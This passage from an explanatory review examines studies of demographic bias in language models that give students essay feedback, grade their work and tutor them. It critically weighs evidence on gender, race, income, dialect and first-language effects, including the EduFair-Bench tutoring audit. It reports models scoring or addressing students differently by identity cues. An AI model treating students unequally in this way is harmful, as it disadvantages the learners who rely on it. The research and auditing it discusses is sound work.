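The experiment with stated gender has a similar weakness. Feedback can change in ways that don't matter, such as when a model writes "Well done, Emily." If gender were driving the result, feedback for Alex should fall somewhere between John's and Emily's, but it was nearly as far from each of them as they were from each other. With GPT-4o mini, the shift was 0.0164 between John and Emily, 0.0131 between John and Alex, and 0.0163 between Emily and Alex. This is consistent with the models responding partly to the three different names and schools. Comparing feedback for two boys' names at the same school would show how much of the shift has nothing to do with gender.

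### The people in an essay and its author

Swapping gendered words changes the gender of people in the essay, which may indicate little about the student's own gender. In one essay about Venus, "she" is the author of the article the class had read. In another, the student argues with "my mother" about buying a car, as a boy or a girl might. A model that responds differently after the swap may have a bias about women in general without treating female students differently.

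Swapping gendered words in an essay would signal the student's gender only if models infer it from such details. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, asked GPT-4o to label the author of each essay as male, female or uncertain. When it chose male or female, it was right about 86% to 96% of the time. An essay can therefore reveal its author's gender to a model, but this doesn't show which details revealed it, or whether a model makes such guesses when the prompt asks only for feedback.

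Models can also favor one gender when guessing who wrote a text. Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, gave GPT-3.5 short phrases containing gender stereotypes and recorded the gender it assigned to the writer. It usually assigned feminine phrases to a girl or woman, but often did the same with masculine ones. In one phrase, a child had drawn a self-portrait of "a boy with blonde curls," and GPT-3.5 assigned it to a female writer nine times out of ten. With a model like that, changing "he" to "she" in an essay might not change the gender it assigns to the writer.

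Some languages offer a cleaner test because their grammar can reveal the writer's own gender. In Spanish, for example, a tired boy would describe himself as *cansado* and a tired girl would use *cansada*. *Beyond Names*, which tested commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, found that grammatical markers alone changed the models' educational recommendations, producing up to 76% of the bias that appeared with names. The study did not cover essay feedback, but its method would suit it.

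### How the wording differed

To find out how the feedback had changed, Du and colleagues read examples and ran word counts on samples of 50 texts from GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B. They took the examples from clusters where the groups' feedback was most clearly separate, so these may show larger differences than typical feedback does. They did not report a similar analysis for the other four models.

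The main distinction is between autonomy-supportive wording, such as "you could explore," and controlling wording, such as "you must." When told that John wrote the essay, GPT-4o mini used phrases such as "If you're interested in this." Its feedback to Emily included "Avoid overly complex sentences" and "Focus on the errors I mentioned." It also praised Emily more often for enthusiasm and John more often for technical skill.

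The counts are much less striking than these quotations. GPT-4o mini's feedback scored 28.0 for autonomy-supportive wording for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex. The gap between John and Emily is about 3%, and the score was lowest for Alex, whose gender the prompt didn't state.

Some other differences were larger. GPT-4o mini used "I" and similar words twice as often for Emily as for John, though they were rare in both cases (about one word in 600 and one in 1,250). In the swap experiment, words such as "you" and "your" made up 15.8% of Llama's feedback on essays with female words substituted, compared with 8.5% for the originals. Part of this difference may be due to Llama addressing the student instead of a teacher. One of its comments on an original essay began "The student demonstrates a basic understanding," while one on a swapped essay began "Your essay is a delightful and engaging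 account." The prompt's request for help "generating feedback" didn't specify who would read it.

The finding of a more controlling tone for girls is hard to reconcile with the hedged wording ("consider," "may") that Tan and colleagues found in feedback for female students. In both studies, feedback for girls was warmer and more personal, which is compatible with a controlling tone, but the results on directness were opposite. The studies used different models and prompts, which may explain the conflict. The Stanford result from Tan and colleagues has stronger evidence, since it comes from 600 essays and at least two models showed the same pattern. The case for a controlling tone rests mainly on 50 texts per group from one model and a very small gap, so it would be premature to tell teachers that chatbots are more controlling towards girls.

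### Whether a biased assistant changes what students write

Students also use language models to help them write, and a biased assistant might influence how they describe other people. *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models* (Wambsganss, Su and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this, with 231 students who wrote reviews of business plans in German. Some received sentence suggestions from GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, all long superseded, and a control group of 40 wrote without help. Another 52 students in a classroom got advice from an older kind of program.

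The researchers measured how often other words appeared near male words compared with female words, using a score on which zero means no difference. Every group's average was close to zero, and the groups with a language model did not differ significantly from the control group.

This result offers limited reassurance. The suggestions showed no measurable gender bias, so the students had no measurable bias to pick up. The business plan was about ski instruction, which the researchers acknowledge gave little occasion for gender stereotypes. Scores also varied so much within each group of 40 to 50 people that only a difference of roughly 0.2 or more between group averages would have stood out. The largest gap between a language model group and the control group was 0.16.

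In a later study, *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2024) had 414 people write short stories, some with next-word suggestions like those on a phone. They set the suggestions either to follow gender stereotypes or to go against them. Without suggestions, people made a president male about 15 times as often as female. Stereotyped suggestions did not change this significantly, perhaps because there was little room for it to get worse. Suggesting a female president reduced the male-to-female ratio to 2.4, and suggesting a female doctor reduced the ratio for doctors from 6.3 to 1.2.

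Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, used a task closer to schoolwork and an assistant that could do more than suggest the next word. They asked 123 undergraduates to write a career plan for a student described in a short biography. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. One group had no assistant. The other two used Llama-3.3-70B, with hidden instructions to suggest careers based only on skills and experience in one group and to follow gender stereotypes in the other.

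A classifier then counted the sentences about goals, independence or achievement. Without an assistant, these made up 75% of plans for men and 63% of plans for women, so the students had their own bias. With the stereotyping assistant, the figure for women fell to 48% and the figure for men hardly changed, at 72%. The share of plans that recommended a job typical of the person's gender rose from 45% to 71%. With the neutral assistant, the gap between men and women was three points and no longer significant.

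Each group had only about 20 plans for each gender. Both assistants also had special instructions, so an ordinary chatbot might fall anywhere between them. But the students judged the assistants' influence on them poorly. Those who used the stereotyping assistant rated its effect on their recommendations slightly lower than those who used the neutral one did, and none of the 42 reported noticing anything unusual in its suggestions.

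## Scores and grades

Much of the research on scores used models from 2023 and 2024 that companies have since replaced. The results are now mostly of historical interest, but they still show how hard it is to design a good test.

### Stated and implied race

In *Implicit bias in large language models*, Warr, Oster and Isaac (2024) gave GPT-3.5 identical samples of student writing with different descriptions of the student. According to the review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), the students were imaginary eighth-graders who differed in race, social class and type of school.

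GPT-3.5 gave higher scores when the prompt stated the student's race than in the control, but its scores for Black and White students did not differ significantly. Gaps appeared when the description only hinted at race. Mishra's *BAIS*, a summary of the experiment, reports "substantial" gaps between students who had low incomes or attended public schools and affluent students at elite private schools. *Racist or just biased?*, by Warr, Mishra and Oster, adds that GPT-3.5 raised the score of a student described as Black but lowered it for one who "attended an inner-city school," a phrase Americans often associate with Black neighborhoods.

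The researchers suspect that OpenAI trained the model to avoid bias when a prompt mentions race openly, but they could not prove it. However, attending an elite private school suggests wealth at least as clearly as it suggests race. A model that marked down poor students of every race would produce the same gap. That would still be unfair, but the bias would be about income rather than race. Researchers could separate the two by describing Black and White students at both kinds of school.

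GPT-3.5 was also more likely to show bias when the student's description changed within a single chat. The prompt then still includes earlier students and their scores, so the model can respond to differences between students. A teacher who grades a whole class in one conversation creates the same situation.

Newer models have also given higher scores when a prompt describes the writer. *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*, a 2026 conference paper, reports the scores that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 gave in May 2025 to personal writing by 652 teenagers. Each model scored every text out of 100, with and without the writer's demographic details and with and without a rubric (a written scoring guide). Adding the details raised scores by about 2.2 points, and adding the rubric lowered them by about 3.

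The results by race don't support very well the researchers' suggestion that newer models may inflate marginalized students' scores to appear fair. White students gained 1.7 points, Hispanic students 1.8 and mixed-race students 2.2, while the changes for Black and Asian students were not significant. It seems more likely that scores rise somewhat whenever the prompt describes a person, which would also explain why GPT-3.5 scored both Black and White students above the control. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of race, because each description combined several characteristics, including an invented religion and income level, and the researchers didn't swap the descriptions between texts.

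*Beyond the Score* covers the same number of texts and adds Gemini 2.5 Pro. The demographic details changed both the models' scores and their stated reasons, which often gave more weight to formal structure and less to emotional depth or cultural expression. A model can therefore apply different criteria to a text and still give it the same score.

Some published examples are much weaker evidence. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), mainly a study of how well AI scores short answers, includes a demonstration in which ChatGPT scored a third-grade essay higher when the student was described as "White" than when the student was described as "Black." Because this is a single essay, the difference may only reflect how much ChatGPT's scores vary when the same prompt is run again.

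### One word about music

Teachers rarely tell a chatbot a student's race, so Mishra, Warr and Oster hid a hint in the essay itself in *GenAI is Racist. Period* (2024). They used a paragraph by an imaginary seventh-grader about getting ready to study. It has spelling mistakes such as "focuz" and "suplies," and the student walks around "with some rap music playing." A second version replaces "rap" with "classical." They sent each version 50 times to five models, asking for "highly personalized feedback" and a score from 0 to 100.

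Some readers objected that classical music was a poor stand-in for race. The researchers then repeated the test with country music, which Americans associate more with White listeners. The table gives the average scores from both tests.

| Model | Classical | Rap | Rap, second test | Country, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.7 | 82.5 | 83.1 | 82.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 79.0 | 77.2 | 77.7 | 78.3 |
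| GPT-4o | 84.7 | 83.5 | 85.1 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus | 81.0 | 80.8 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| Gemini (May 2024) | 81.4 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 79.8 |

Every model gave the classical version a higher average score than the rap version, but only GPT-4 Turbo's gap, 1.7 points, was statistically significant. If the word made no difference, all five gaps would still be in the same direction by chance about one time in 16. The effect disappeared in the second test, and three of the five models scored rap above country.

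The second set of rap scores also shows how far an average of 50 runs can drift when the essay stays the same. GPT-4o's average rose by 1.6 points, more than its original 1.2-point gap between classical and rap. For Claude and Gemini, both the gap and the drift were under half a point. Only the two oldest OpenAI models had gaps well above their drift.

The clearest result was in the reading level of Claude's feedback, based on the length of words and sentences. Its comments were at a ninth-grade level (9.2) for the classical version and at 8.3 for rap. In the second test, the level was 8.3 again for rap and 8.5 for country, so the word "classical" seems to have raised it. The reading level of the other models' feedback differed much less, and Gemini's was higher for rap.

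Warr and colleagues acknowledge a plausible explanation that doesn't involve the student's race. Many websites claim that classical music helps people concentrate, and the essay is about preparing to study, so a model may have treated the music as a better study habit. They reply that the prestige of classical music has a racial history. That may be true, but the experiment can't test where the association came from. Their second title, *Racist or just biased?*, describes the evidence more fairly than their first.

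*Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a later conference paper (2026), added hints about wealth to math homework. Eight models graded two versions of the same six answers, 30 times each. One version mentioned Whole Foods, a Tesla and violin recitals. The other mentioned Dollar General, a pickup truck and quinceañeras, a Latin American tradition that suggests ethnicity as well as income. Four of the six answers were correct, so both versions should have scored 67%.

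Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the poorer student's work 10 points lower on average, and GPT-4 Turbo scored it 2 points lower. Each of the six answers was worth about 17 points, so a 10-point gap equals marking one more answer wrong in six out of ten gradings. Five models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, showed no gap, but they gave both versions full marks every time, even though a third of the answers were wrong. Because they missed every mistake, their equal scores aren't evidence that they were fair.

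### Scores on real students' essays

Johnson and Zhang, researchers at the testing organization ETS, compared GPT-4o's scores with those of expert human graders on 13,121 essays from the PERSUADE collection. Their results, from an unpublished 2024 draft, appeared in The Hechinger Report. GPT-4o and the humans used the same 1-to-6 scoring guide, and neither was given the students' race.

GPT-4o gave an average score of 2.8, and the humans gave 3.7. Asian American students had the highest averages from both, with 3.2 from GPT-4o and 4.3 from the humans, a gap of 1.1 points. The gap for White, Black and Hispanic students was about 0.9 points. Before rounding, the gap for Asian American students was roughly a quarter of a point wider.

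This can't show that the model reacted to race, because the groups wrote different essays, which differed most obviously in quality. Asian American students wrote the strongest essays on average, and GPT-4o gave especially few high scores, awarding three sixes where the human raters awarded 732.

Suppose GPT-4o's score rises by only two thirds of a point for each point on the human scale, whoever wrote the essay. An average essay gets 3.7 from the humans and 2.8 from the model, a shortfall of 0.9. If a group averages 4.3 from the humans, 0.6 points higher, the model's average for that group would be only 0.4 points higher, or 3.2. The group's shortfall would be 1.1, the same as ETS found for Asian American students.

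However, a compressed scale doesn't explain the results for the other groups so well. In a letter below the Hechinger Report article, a reader calculated that GPT-4o's scores were 77% of the human ones for White students, 75% for Asian American students and 73% for Black and Hispanic students. If White, Black and Hispanic students all lost about 0.9 points, the human averages must have been near 3.9 for White students and 3.3 for Black and Hispanic students. Compression should then have lowered White students' scores by about 0.2 points more, but they fell by about the same amount. The choice of measure also matters, because Asian American students lost the most points but Black and Hispanic students lost the largest share of their scores.

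Johnson and Zhang did not show GPT-4o any graded examples. In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025) gave the same model a sample essay for each score and told it how common each score was. They tested about 5,200 student essays from the ASAP 2.0 collection. GPT-4o's average score was close to the human average for every group, and for Asian and Pacific Islander students the difference was not statistically significant. The extra shortfall in the ETS study may therefore have depended on the prompt, though the two studies also used different essays.

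GPT-4o still gave too many 3s and 4s. According to the prompt, 0.61% of essays earned a 6, which would be about 30 of the 5,200, but the model awarded none. This compression can raise the scores of weak essays. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) found that GPT and Llama models tended to score short or underdeveloped essays higher than human graders did. Scoring essays near the middle makes the gaps between groups look smaller, but it also denies top marks to the strongest writers in every group.

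Burleigh and colleagues found a medium-to-large gap (0.71 standard deviations) between GPT-4o's scores for Black students and for Asian and Pacific Islander students. Human scores differed in the same direction. The researchers recommend comparing students whose work is equally good to show whether the model adds to the gap.

Older scoring systems have erred in the other direction. In a 2012 study described by The Hechinger Report, the ETS program e-rater tended to score essays by test-takers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong too high. One possible reason is that some of them had memorized well-structured paragraphs, and human graders noticed when these were off topic. A system built on the early language model BERT also gave Asian Americans higher scores than humans did on a reading test. So automated graders do not always underrate Asian students.

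### Guessing who wrote an essay

Even when a prompt doesn't identify the student, a model might infer identity from the writing and let that affect the score. Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, looked for signs of this inside XLNet, an older language model that they had trained to score essays. According to Yang and colleagues, the model's internal numerical representations of the essays differed between demographic groups. This shows that the information was available to the model, but not that the model used it.

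Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 5,592 essays on six topics from the PERSUADE dataset. In separate sessions, they asked it to guess each writer's gender, guess the writer's first-language background, and score the essay. GPT-4o gave a definite answer about gender for only 8% of essays on average. For language background, it almost always chose "native" or "non-native" and was right about 82% of the time.

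Because 90% of the writers were native speakers of English, a program that answered "native" every time would have been right more often than GPT-4o, which must have labeled several hundred native speakers as non-native. GPT-4o did better than such a program on one topic, distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native speakers and GPT-4o was right 86% of the time.

Its scores showed little or no gender bias, but language background mattered more. When it correctly guessed that a writer was a non-native speaker, its scoring error was about a third of a point larger on the six-point scale than when it guessed wrong. For native speakers, the error was slightly smaller when the guess was correct. A larger error can mean a score that is too high or too low.

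GPT-4o guessed whether students were native speakers and scored their essays in separate sessions, so the stated guess can't have influenced the score. An essay with many unusual phrases is easier to identify as non-native and may also be harder to score accurately. Two thirds of the non-native speakers wrote on the distance learning topic, so the overall result also depends heavily on one assignment. An audit could add "native speaker" or "non-native speaker" to the same essays to test directly whether identifying a student as non-native changes the score. Earlier research that Yang and colleagues cite found no significant difference in GPT-4's scoring by gender or first language.

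*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) examined first languages in more detail. Gayed trained Gemma 3, an open model from Google, on 480 graded essays and then had it score 12,100 others from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The writers had 11 first languages, and ETS had sorted their essays into low, medium and high proficiency bands. Within each band, Gemma gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of East Asian languages.

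Comparing essays within a band removes much of the difference in quality that complicates the ETS study. Some difference remains, because the three bands are broad and one group's essays may be nearer the top of each. Gayed ruled out the makeup of the 480 training essays as the cause. The result concerns international test-takers, so it provides little evidence about Asian American students, many of whom grew up speaking English.

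### The same answer in a different style

Researchers can avoid comparing unequal essays by rewriting one answer in several styles. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers to 20 questions each in math, programming and essay writing. They made three versions of every answer: one with grammar and spelling errors, one in informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. For example, an informal math answer reads "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides," and one with non-native phrasing reads "2x is becoming 8."

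Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, graded all the versions on a scale of 1 to 10. Their instructions were to judge only the content and not to penalize grammar, spelling, informal language or non-standard English. The table shows how many points the essays lost on average.

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
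| Grammar and spelling errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six penalties were statistically significant, and the larger ones varied little from essay to essay. The average and spread of Llama's penalties for informal language imply that at least 16 of the 20 essays lost exactly two points. Qwen's penalties for non-native phrasing are consistent with 18 essays losing one point and two losing none.

The only significant penalty in math was Qwen's 0.40 points for non-native phrasing, and there were none in programming. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that bias grows as grading becomes more subjective, which makes sense, since a grader can check an equation regardless of the wording around it. But the models gave nearly full marks to most math answers, and their math scores didn't correlate with the human scores. All the answers were meant to be correct, so the experiment doesn't show how models grade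 partly wrong answers.

An essay's content is also harder to keep fixed than an equation's. Slang can make a claim less precise or remove a link between two ideas, and a fair grader might deduct points for that. The researchers wrote the essays, altered them and assigned the human scores themselves, so an independent check that each pair made an equally good argument would strengthen the result. Still, Llama's two-point penalty is large for a change that was supposed to affect only style.

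None of the prompts mentioned race or gender, so the penalties are relevant here only to the extent that some groups of students write in these styles more than others. That link is clear for non-native speakers but much weaker for informal language, which students of every background use.

A small test by a parent suggests that a newer model may handle this better. In the blog post *I ran over 1,000 API calls to find out how ChatGPT grades*, the parent rewrote an average essay with errors common among non-native speakers, such as "informations" and "must to go." Four OpenAI models scored it using a rubric with separate marks for organization, evidence and conventions (grammar, spelling and punctuation). All four gave the new version a lower total. Three of them, including GPT-5.2, took points off only for conventions, as the rubric required. GPT-4o also took off 0.45 out of 4 points for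 organization and 0.65 out of 4 for evidence, although the argument had not changed.

The parent used only one essay and is not a linguist, so the result only suggests that GPT-5.2 improved on GPT-4o and doesn't measure by how much. Separate marks are still useful, because a single overall score doesn't show whether a model only deducted points for grammar, which may be part of the assignment, or also underrated the student's reasoning.

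### Dialect

The same distinction applies to African American English. A teacher may reasonably expect standard English in a formal essay and lower the mark for conventions when a student doesn't use it, but the dialect is not a reason to think less of the student's intelligence or argument.

Models do seem to form lower opinions of people who write in African American English. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) compares models' ratings of tweets in African American English and standard American English. The models more often gave the African American English tweets low ratings for positive traits and high ratings for negative ones. The bias was stronger when a model saw both dialects together. This resembles what Warr, Oster and Isaac found when descriptions changed within one chat. It is another reason to be careful about grading several students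 in a single conversation.

Post-training may be part of the cause. Companies often use a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies so that the chatbot can learn to produce the ones people prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on matched texts in African American English and mainstream English. The reward models often scored the African American English texts lower, and they matched human preferences 4% less accurately on average for these texts. A chatbot trained on such scores could learn the same preference, but the study did not test whether it carries over to grading.

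With only two dialects, it is hard to tell whether a model is responding to race or to social prestige, as with rap and classical music. Abdullah and Orji at Dalhousie University addressed this by adding Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They wrote 260 groups of sentences with the same meaning in all four varieties and had ten open models judge the writer as a possible tenant, neighbor or roommate (Dalhousie News, *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?*, 2026). The models still associated different varieties with different stereotypes.

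However, choosing a roommate and rating a stranger's tweet are both very different from grading an essay. A direct test would take real student essays, have speakers of African American English write matched versions in the dialect, and ask current models for separate marks on argument and conventions. If only the conventions mark fell, schools would have to decide how much standard English should count. If the argument mark fell too, the model would be marking down the reasoning because of the dialect.

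## Tutoring conversations

A conversation is harder to audit than a single reply because the student's next message depends on the tutor's last one. Researchers can send the same essay under every label, but two tutoring sessions match only until the tutor's first reply. If one student gets a slightly plainer hint, that student may solve the problem at once while the other makes a new mistake, and the tutor is then replying to different messages.

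An audit could find that a chatbot tutor asks girls fewer questions because it treats them differently throughout the conversation, or because one early hint worked and left less to ask about. Chance also affects a conversation more than a single reply, because a random difference in the first turn can grow over later turns.

One way around this is to write half a conversation in advance, give it to the tutor under each label and compare only the next reply. That keeps the comparison fair but misses differences that build up over a session. The other way is to have a second language model play the student and let the conversation continue.

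Tutoring systems receive cues about real students. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, the tutor prompt included the student's first name and a line about expected performance. At the lowest level, that line was "The student is predicted to really struggle." In the Stanford study of essay feedback, labels about achievement changed the comments more than labels about race did.

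### Five tutors and a simulated student

*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated student to test five tutors in math, physics and chemistry. Three are small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and TutorRL-7B, a version of Qwen with extra training in how to teach. The other two are OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a larger Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. All five models were at least a year old when the study came out in September 2026.

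The researchers took 907 math problems from a collection of tutoring dialogues. They kept only problems on which the original student had made at least two mistakes and then recovered, since a tutor has little to do if the student gets everything right. The 500 physics and 500 chemistry questions came from a science quiz collection that has no dialogues, so the researchers couldn't filter them this way. To save money, they gave GPT-5 mini only 30% of the questions.

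Llama 3.1 8B played the student in every conversation, with instructions to be "struggling and unmotivated," make mistakes and often ask for the answer. The tutor was told to guide the student without giving the answer. Each conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if the tutor stated or confirmed the answer.

The tutor's prompt also included one fact about the student, such as "This is a Grade 9 female student taking a math class." The fact was the student's gender, family income (low, middle or high), first language (English or another) or immigration status (immigrant or native-born). The student model did not receive this fact, so it could not imitate a student from that group.

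Zhao and colleagues attribute any difference between two conversations to the tutor's response to the label, but some of it may be chance. Although they reduced the randomness in the student model's wording, they did not report how much results varied across repeat runs. The study also had no unlabeled control, so a gap between immigrant and native-born students doesn't show which group's tutoring changed.

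### Nine measures and an AI judge

Another language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, judged every tutor reply on five points:

- whether the tutor responded to the student's actual mistake ("Can you go through your steps again?" doesn't count)
- whether it gave away the answer or a key step
- whether it broke the problem down by asking about one concrete step, without answering its own question
- whether the reply left the student with something specific to do
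- whether it corrected the student gently ("not quite") or bluntly ("Incorrect")

The mistake and tone measures apply only when the student has just made a mistake. The other four measures are the tutor's number of turns, words per turn, share of turns containing a question, and word count relative to the student's.

To check the judge, three education researchers classified 180 tutor replies from 18 conversations without knowing which label the tutor had received. Agreement between the judge and the researchers was good. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it was 1.00 for tone, 0.94 for mistakes, 0.87 for giving away answers and 0.79 for the other two measures. The sample covered only three of the five tutors.

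The judge tended to be too generous when a tutor answered its own question. In one conversation, the tutor asked why a "supercritical fluid" is called that and hinted at the reason in the next sentence. The judge counted this as leaving the student something to do, but the human labelers did not. Zhao and colleagues argue that such errors affect both groups equally and so can't create a gap, but the errors could still hide one. If a tutor answered its own questions more often for immigrants, the judge would give it credit for the replies that made its teaching worse.

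### The rank-biserial correlation

For each question, the researchers subtracted one group's score from the other's. They summarized these differences with the rank-biserial correlation, which runs from −1 to +1.

Take four questions on which the differences between groups A and B are +0.1, +0.2, −0.3 and +0.4. Ignoring the signs, rank them from smallest to largest: 1, 2, 3 and 4. The ranks of the positive differences add up to 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, and the only negative difference has rank 3. Then:

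r = (7 − 3) / (7 + 3) = 0.4

So group A did better by this measure. The value of r would be 1 if every difference favored A and 0 if the ranks were evenly balanced. The researchers treat 0.1, a 55–45 split of the ranks, as the smallest meaningful value.

The measure has two limitations. It reflects how consistently one group comes out ahead but hardly reflects the size of the gap. Changing +0.4 to +0.9 in the example leaves r at 0.4. It also ignores questions where the groups tied, so a large r can come from a few conversations.

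The main results are averages of the absolute value of r, ignoring any minus signs. These averages don't show which group did better, and they come out positive even when there is no bias. If we chose the four signs in the example by coin flip, r would average zero, but its absolute value would average 0.45, more than the 0.4 we just calculated.

More questions reduce this problem but don't remove it. With no real bias and no ties, the average absolute r would be about 0.04 for 500 questions, 0.08 for 150 and 0.23 for 15, the smallest number of pairs the researchers accepted. GPT-5 mini had only 150 questions each in physics and chemistry, so its averages should make it look more biased than the other tutors even if it is equally fair.

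### Stated gender, income, language and immigration

The table shows the average absolute r for the five judged measures, averaged over the three subjects.

| Tutor | Gender | Family income | First language | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.057 | 0.079 | 0.063 | 0.068 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.120 | 0.140 | 0.088 | 0.105 |
| TutorRL-7B | 0.093 | 0.078 | 0.153 | 0.056 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.032 | 0.087 | 0.179 | 0.164 |
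| GPT-5 mini | 0.120 | 0.125 | 0.119 | 0.094 |
| Average | 0.084 | 0.102 | 0.120 | 0.097 |

Gender had a smaller average effect than first language or immigration. Zhao and colleagues conclude that language and immigration matter more than gender and income, but the averages support this only for language, because income had a slightly larger effect than immigration. Much of the pattern also comes from the DeepSeek model. Without it, gender has a higher average effect (0.098) than immigration (0.081).

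They also conclude that a more capable tutor isn't necessarily fairer, because Llama 3.1 8B, which they describe as the weakest, had the smallest gaps. The comparison with GPT-5 mini is doubtful because of its smaller sample, but the Qwen and DeepSeek models answered as many questions as Llama.

The tutors wrote roughly as much to every group. The average absolute r was about 0.06 for both word count and number of turns, not far above what chance would produce. The share of turns containing a question varied more between groups, with an average absolute r of about 0.12.

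The signed results show no consistent direction. The largest gap in the study is DeepSeek's −0.63 for spotting mistakes in physics when the label gave the student's first language. TutorRL's result on the same measure in physics was +0.40. Qwen's tone differed by gender in opposite directions in chemistry (+0.25) and physics (−0.51).

Each of the 20 combinations of a judged measure and a student characteristic has 15 results (five tutors in three subjects). If tutors generally favored one group, most of those 15 results should point in the same direction. Only one combination, gender and spotting mistakes, had more than ten results in the same direction (12 of 15). Across all 20 combinations, that is no more agreement than coin flips would produce. Individual tutors may still be biased, but these results don't support a general claim that AI tutors help one group more.

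Zhao and colleagues don't say which group a positive sign favors, so it is also unclear which group benefits from any particular gap. For income, they don't say which two of the three levels the sign refers to.

Their confidence intervals don't show which gaps are real either. They say the intervals come from bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the questions to see how much r changes. These intervals should be wider for GPT-5 mini, which had fewer questions. Instead, every interval extends 0.1 plus 0.4 times the size of r on either side, up to a maximum of 0.28, regardless of tutor or subject. Under this rule, an interval excludes zero whenever the size of r is more than about 0.17, whether the result rests on 150 questions or 907. Intervals from resampled data would not follow a formula this exactly. Even under this rule, fewer than one in five of the 300 gaps have intervals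 that exclude zero.

### Why physics stands out

The average effect on tone was 0.05 in math, 0.13 in chemistry and 0.18 in physics. The effect on spotting mistakes was also smallest in math and largest in physics. In math, the larger effects more often involved how the tutor broke the problem into steps and whether it left the student something to do.

Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how tutors respond to identity in each subject, but sample size may explain some of it. The tutor's tone and whether it spots mistakes can be compared only when the student makes a mistake under both labels. The math problems were chosen because they lead to mistakes, but the physics and chemistry questions weren't, so these two measures may be based on far fewer conversations in science. The researchers don't report the number of usable pairs for each result, which would show whether this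 is the explanation.

### Names alone

In another version of the test, the tutor received only a name: Michael, Jessica, Wei or Ji-Yoon. This version, the study's only test of race, compared two names common among White Americans with two East Asian names. It included no Black or Hispanic names, so it provides no evidence about how these tutors treat Black or Hispanic students.

Names did produce effects, again mostly in physics, where the average absolute r was 0.14, compared with 0.07 in math and chemistry. The gaps were usually largest when two names differed in both gender and ethnicity. Llama 3.1 8B changed the most, from small gaps for stated characteristics to an average of 0.21 in physics for names that differed in both ways.

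The test used only one name per group, as the essay test did with John and Emily, so any difference could come from the particular name rather than the group. Wei and Ji-Yoon also differ in more than gender, since Wei is a Chinese name and Ji-Yoon is Korean.

### Telling the tutor the wrong gender

The researchers then gave both the tutor and the student model a gender, the same one in some conversations and opposite ones in others. The gap between groups was larger with opposite genders for 11 of the 15 combinations of tutor and subject. For Qwen in math it rose from 0.07 to 0.24, and for GPT-5 mini in physics from 0.17 to 0.29.

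Two separate effects could explain a gap that appears when the student's label doesn't match the gender the student model is playing. Suppose the label "female" raises a tutor's score by two points, while a student model that plays a girl writes messages that lower it by two. When the genders match, the effects cancel and there is no gap. When they don't match, the effects add up to a gap of four points. This explanation is simpler than assuming the mismatch confused the tutor, because the tutor responds to the label in the same way in both cases.

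Under either explanation, the label affects the tutor. But the evidence is only suggestive, because chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 about one time in eight. The question matters because a tutor that guesses gender from a first name will sometimes be wrong.

### Training a tutor to teach

TutorRL-7B's developers started with Qwen2.5 7B and used reinforcement learning to reward good teaching, such as guiding students without giving away answers. Any difference between the two models' gaps should therefore come from that training or from chance.

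The average gap for first language rose from 0.088 to 0.153, and rose in all three subjects. The other three gaps fell: gender from 0.120 to 0.093, income from 0.140 to 0.078 and immigration from 0.105 to 0.056. Zhao and colleagues say the training "redistributes rather than removes bias," which is fair, although the overall average fell slightly.

After training, the gaps also shrank for some teaching behaviors and grew for others. In physics, the average gap in tone fell from 0.29 to 0.16, while the gap in spotting mistakes rose from 0.15 to 0.21. Some gaps changed direction, such as Qwen's gender gap in tone in physics, which went from −0.51 to +0.20. The group that had received blunter corrections now received gentler ones.

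This result shows that a developer can't assume a tutor is fair just because the model it was built from passed an audit. But it comes from one pair of models and one kind of training, so it's unclear whether teaching-specific training usually widens language gaps.

### How difficult an explanation the student gets

Tutors also have to decide how difficult an explanation should be. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (Weissburg, Anand and colleagues, 2024) tested how models make this choice in single replies. The study gave models 27 labels covering race, gender, disability, religion, national origin and income. The main models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, which newer models have since replaced.

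In one task, a model chose among prewritten explanations of the same subject at three or five levels of difficulty. In the other, it wrote its own, and the researchers estimated the text's US school grade level from the length of its words and sentences. Both prompts asked for an explanation suited to "the student's experience and prior knowledge," but the label was often the only information about the student. As in the Stanford study, this design encourages the model to treat identity as relevant.

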